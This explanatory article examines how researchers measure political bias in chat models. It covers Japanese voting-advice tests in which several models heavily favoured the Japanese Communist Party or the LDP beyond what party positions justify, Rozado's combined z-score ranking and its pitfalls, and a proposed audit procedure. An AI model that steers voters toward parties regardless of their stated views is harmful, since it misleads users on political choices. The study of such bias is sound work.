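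When voters stated no opinion, four of the five models recommended the JCP in less than 2% of cases, and three recommended the LDP in 41% to 50%. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to choose for more than half of these voters, so their low shares for every party are weak evidence of which party they would favour.

#### What would show bias

The jump from the control group shows that the models respond to opinions, which is what a voting adviser should do. To detect bias, researchers need to know how often each party deserves a recommendation:

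excess = share of recommendations − share expected from the parties' positions

If three parties match a voter equally well and there is no other reason to prefer one, each should get about a third of the model's recommendations. A party that gets 90% has an excess of about 57 percentage points.

Miyazaki and Hall provide much of the information for this comparison, mostly from a newspaper's party questionnaire. Whenever the Japanese Communist Party (JCP) took a left-leaning position, at least one other party shared it, usually the Social Democratic Party and often Reiwa Shinsengumi. Some models' near-total preference for the JCP is therefore hard to justify by policy alone. There could still be a reason for it, such as the JCP being better known for defending the constitution.

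The regression results include clearer mismatches between recommendations and party positions. The JCP answered "neither" on closer relations with China, while two other parties agreed and two more somewhat agreed. Yet GPT-5 Mini recommended the JCP 60 points more often to voters who wanted cooperation with China, and Gemini did so 42 points more often. The errors did not always favour the left. GPT-5 Mini recommended the LDP 72 points more often to voters who wanted more foreign workers, although the LDP had answered "neither" and three other parties leaned towards an increase.

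A voter's opinion on a single issue gives the model little basis for recommending a party. The University of Copenhagen team built voters from candidates' complete answers, which makes for a stricter test. If a synthetic voter agrees with the Social Democratic Party on all 12 issues and with no other party on more than ten, recommending a different party needs a good explanation.

#### Why the Communist Party

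Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the sources the models find. The JCP's website and newspaper are free to read, while major Japanese news sites block AI companies' software. The party's site was among the most cited sources for several models, which sometimes classified party pages as news media.

But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the preference persisted in later tests without web search. Without search, left-leaning opinions raised the JCP's share by 60 points for GPT-5.4 and 42 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 56 and 43 points with search. The effect became much weaker without search only in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models may have learned the association in training, possibly from the same website.

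The order of the parties could also affect the model's choice. Every prompt listed them in the same order, with the JCP fifth, Reiwa sixth and the Social Democratic Party ninth. A model that picks the first suitable party would always choose the JCP over the other two. Shuffling the list would be an easy way to test this.

### Averaging different measures

Instead of labelling stances on individual issues, Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined four measures of 20 American, French and other chat models, all now outdated:

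- **Language.** Rozado found 1,000 two-word phrases typical of Democrats in Congress and 1,000 typical of Republicans, such as "gun violence" and "illegal immigrants", and measured whose usage a model's texts resembled more.
- **Policy recommendations.** GPT-4o mini labelled each model's proposals on 27 topics as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- **Public figures.** GPT-4o mini also judged how positively the models wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists.
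- **Questionnaires.** Each model took three political orientation tests ten times.

All four measures placed the chat models to the left on average. This agreement is useful evidence because a flaw in the questionnaires, for example, would not affect the phrase counts. But the measures are not fully independent, because two of them use labels from GPT-4o mini.

Rozado ranked the models by converting each result into a z-score (the number of standard deviations from the mean) and averaging each model's four scores. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B ranked as the least biased, followed by Grok, while Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked as the most biased.

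An invented example with two measures shows what this conversion removes:

| Model | Left-leaning proposals | z-score | Democratic phrases | z-score | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | −1.22 | 52% | +1.22 | 0 |
| B | 70% | 0 | 51% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 80% | +1.22 | 50% | −1.22 | 0 |

The three models tie, although C makes far more left-leaning proposals than A and their language hardly differs. This happens because the conversion gives a difference of 2 points as much weight as one of 20. The shared score of zero means only "average for this group". It could be mistaken for neutrality, even though most of the proposals from all three models lean left.

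The conversion has the advantage of removing any constant offset in GPT-4o mini's labels, but it would not remove any tendency to label OpenAI's models differently from the rest.

A combined score can also hide disagreement between the measures it averages. Base models scored near the centre on Rozado's questionnaires but leaned mildly to the left on the other three measures. Rozado suspects that the base models' often incoherent answers added noise. Rozado also acknowledges that a different mix of measures might produce a different ranking.

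### An audit that uses both methods

Researchers could apply party comparison and evaluator grading to the same texts and report the results side by side. A full audit would go as follows:

1. **Choose the issues.** Take them from a current voting advice application, and add the opposite of each proposal to detect yes-saying. Word the neutral prompts as open questions, such as "whether Sweden should adopt the euro".
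2. **Collect the texts.** Ask for an open text, one in favour and one against, using the same writing tasks. Röttger and colleagues recommend about 250 templates with one answer each, which gave nearly the same results as their full set at about a twentieth of the cost. Keep a count of refusals and blank answers.
3. **Measure the distance from the parties.** Have a classifier label the stance of the open texts. Publish the distances with those of two artificial writers, one always neutral and one always in favour.
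4. **Grade the same texts.** Have an evaluator from a model family outside the test rate the open texts for slant, without seeing any party positions. It should also compare the texts for and against each proposal for even-handedness.
5. **Check both sets of labels.** Have people label a random sample, then repeat steps 3 and 4 with another model as classifier and evaluator.
6. **Report each result separately.** Give the party distances, slant ratings, even-handedness and refusals their own columns, with no combined score.

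Reporting the two measures in separate columns helps researchers investigate disagreements between them. Suppose a model's open texts are equally far from the main left-wing and right-wing parties once the neutral baseline is subtracted, but the evaluator rates most of them as left-leaning. The texts may present both sides but describe the left more favourably, which a stance label of "neutral" would miss. Alternatively, the evaluator may consistently rate texts as further left than they are. If the human raters also see a slant in the sample, favourable wording is the more likely explanation, and the researchers can look for it in the texts.
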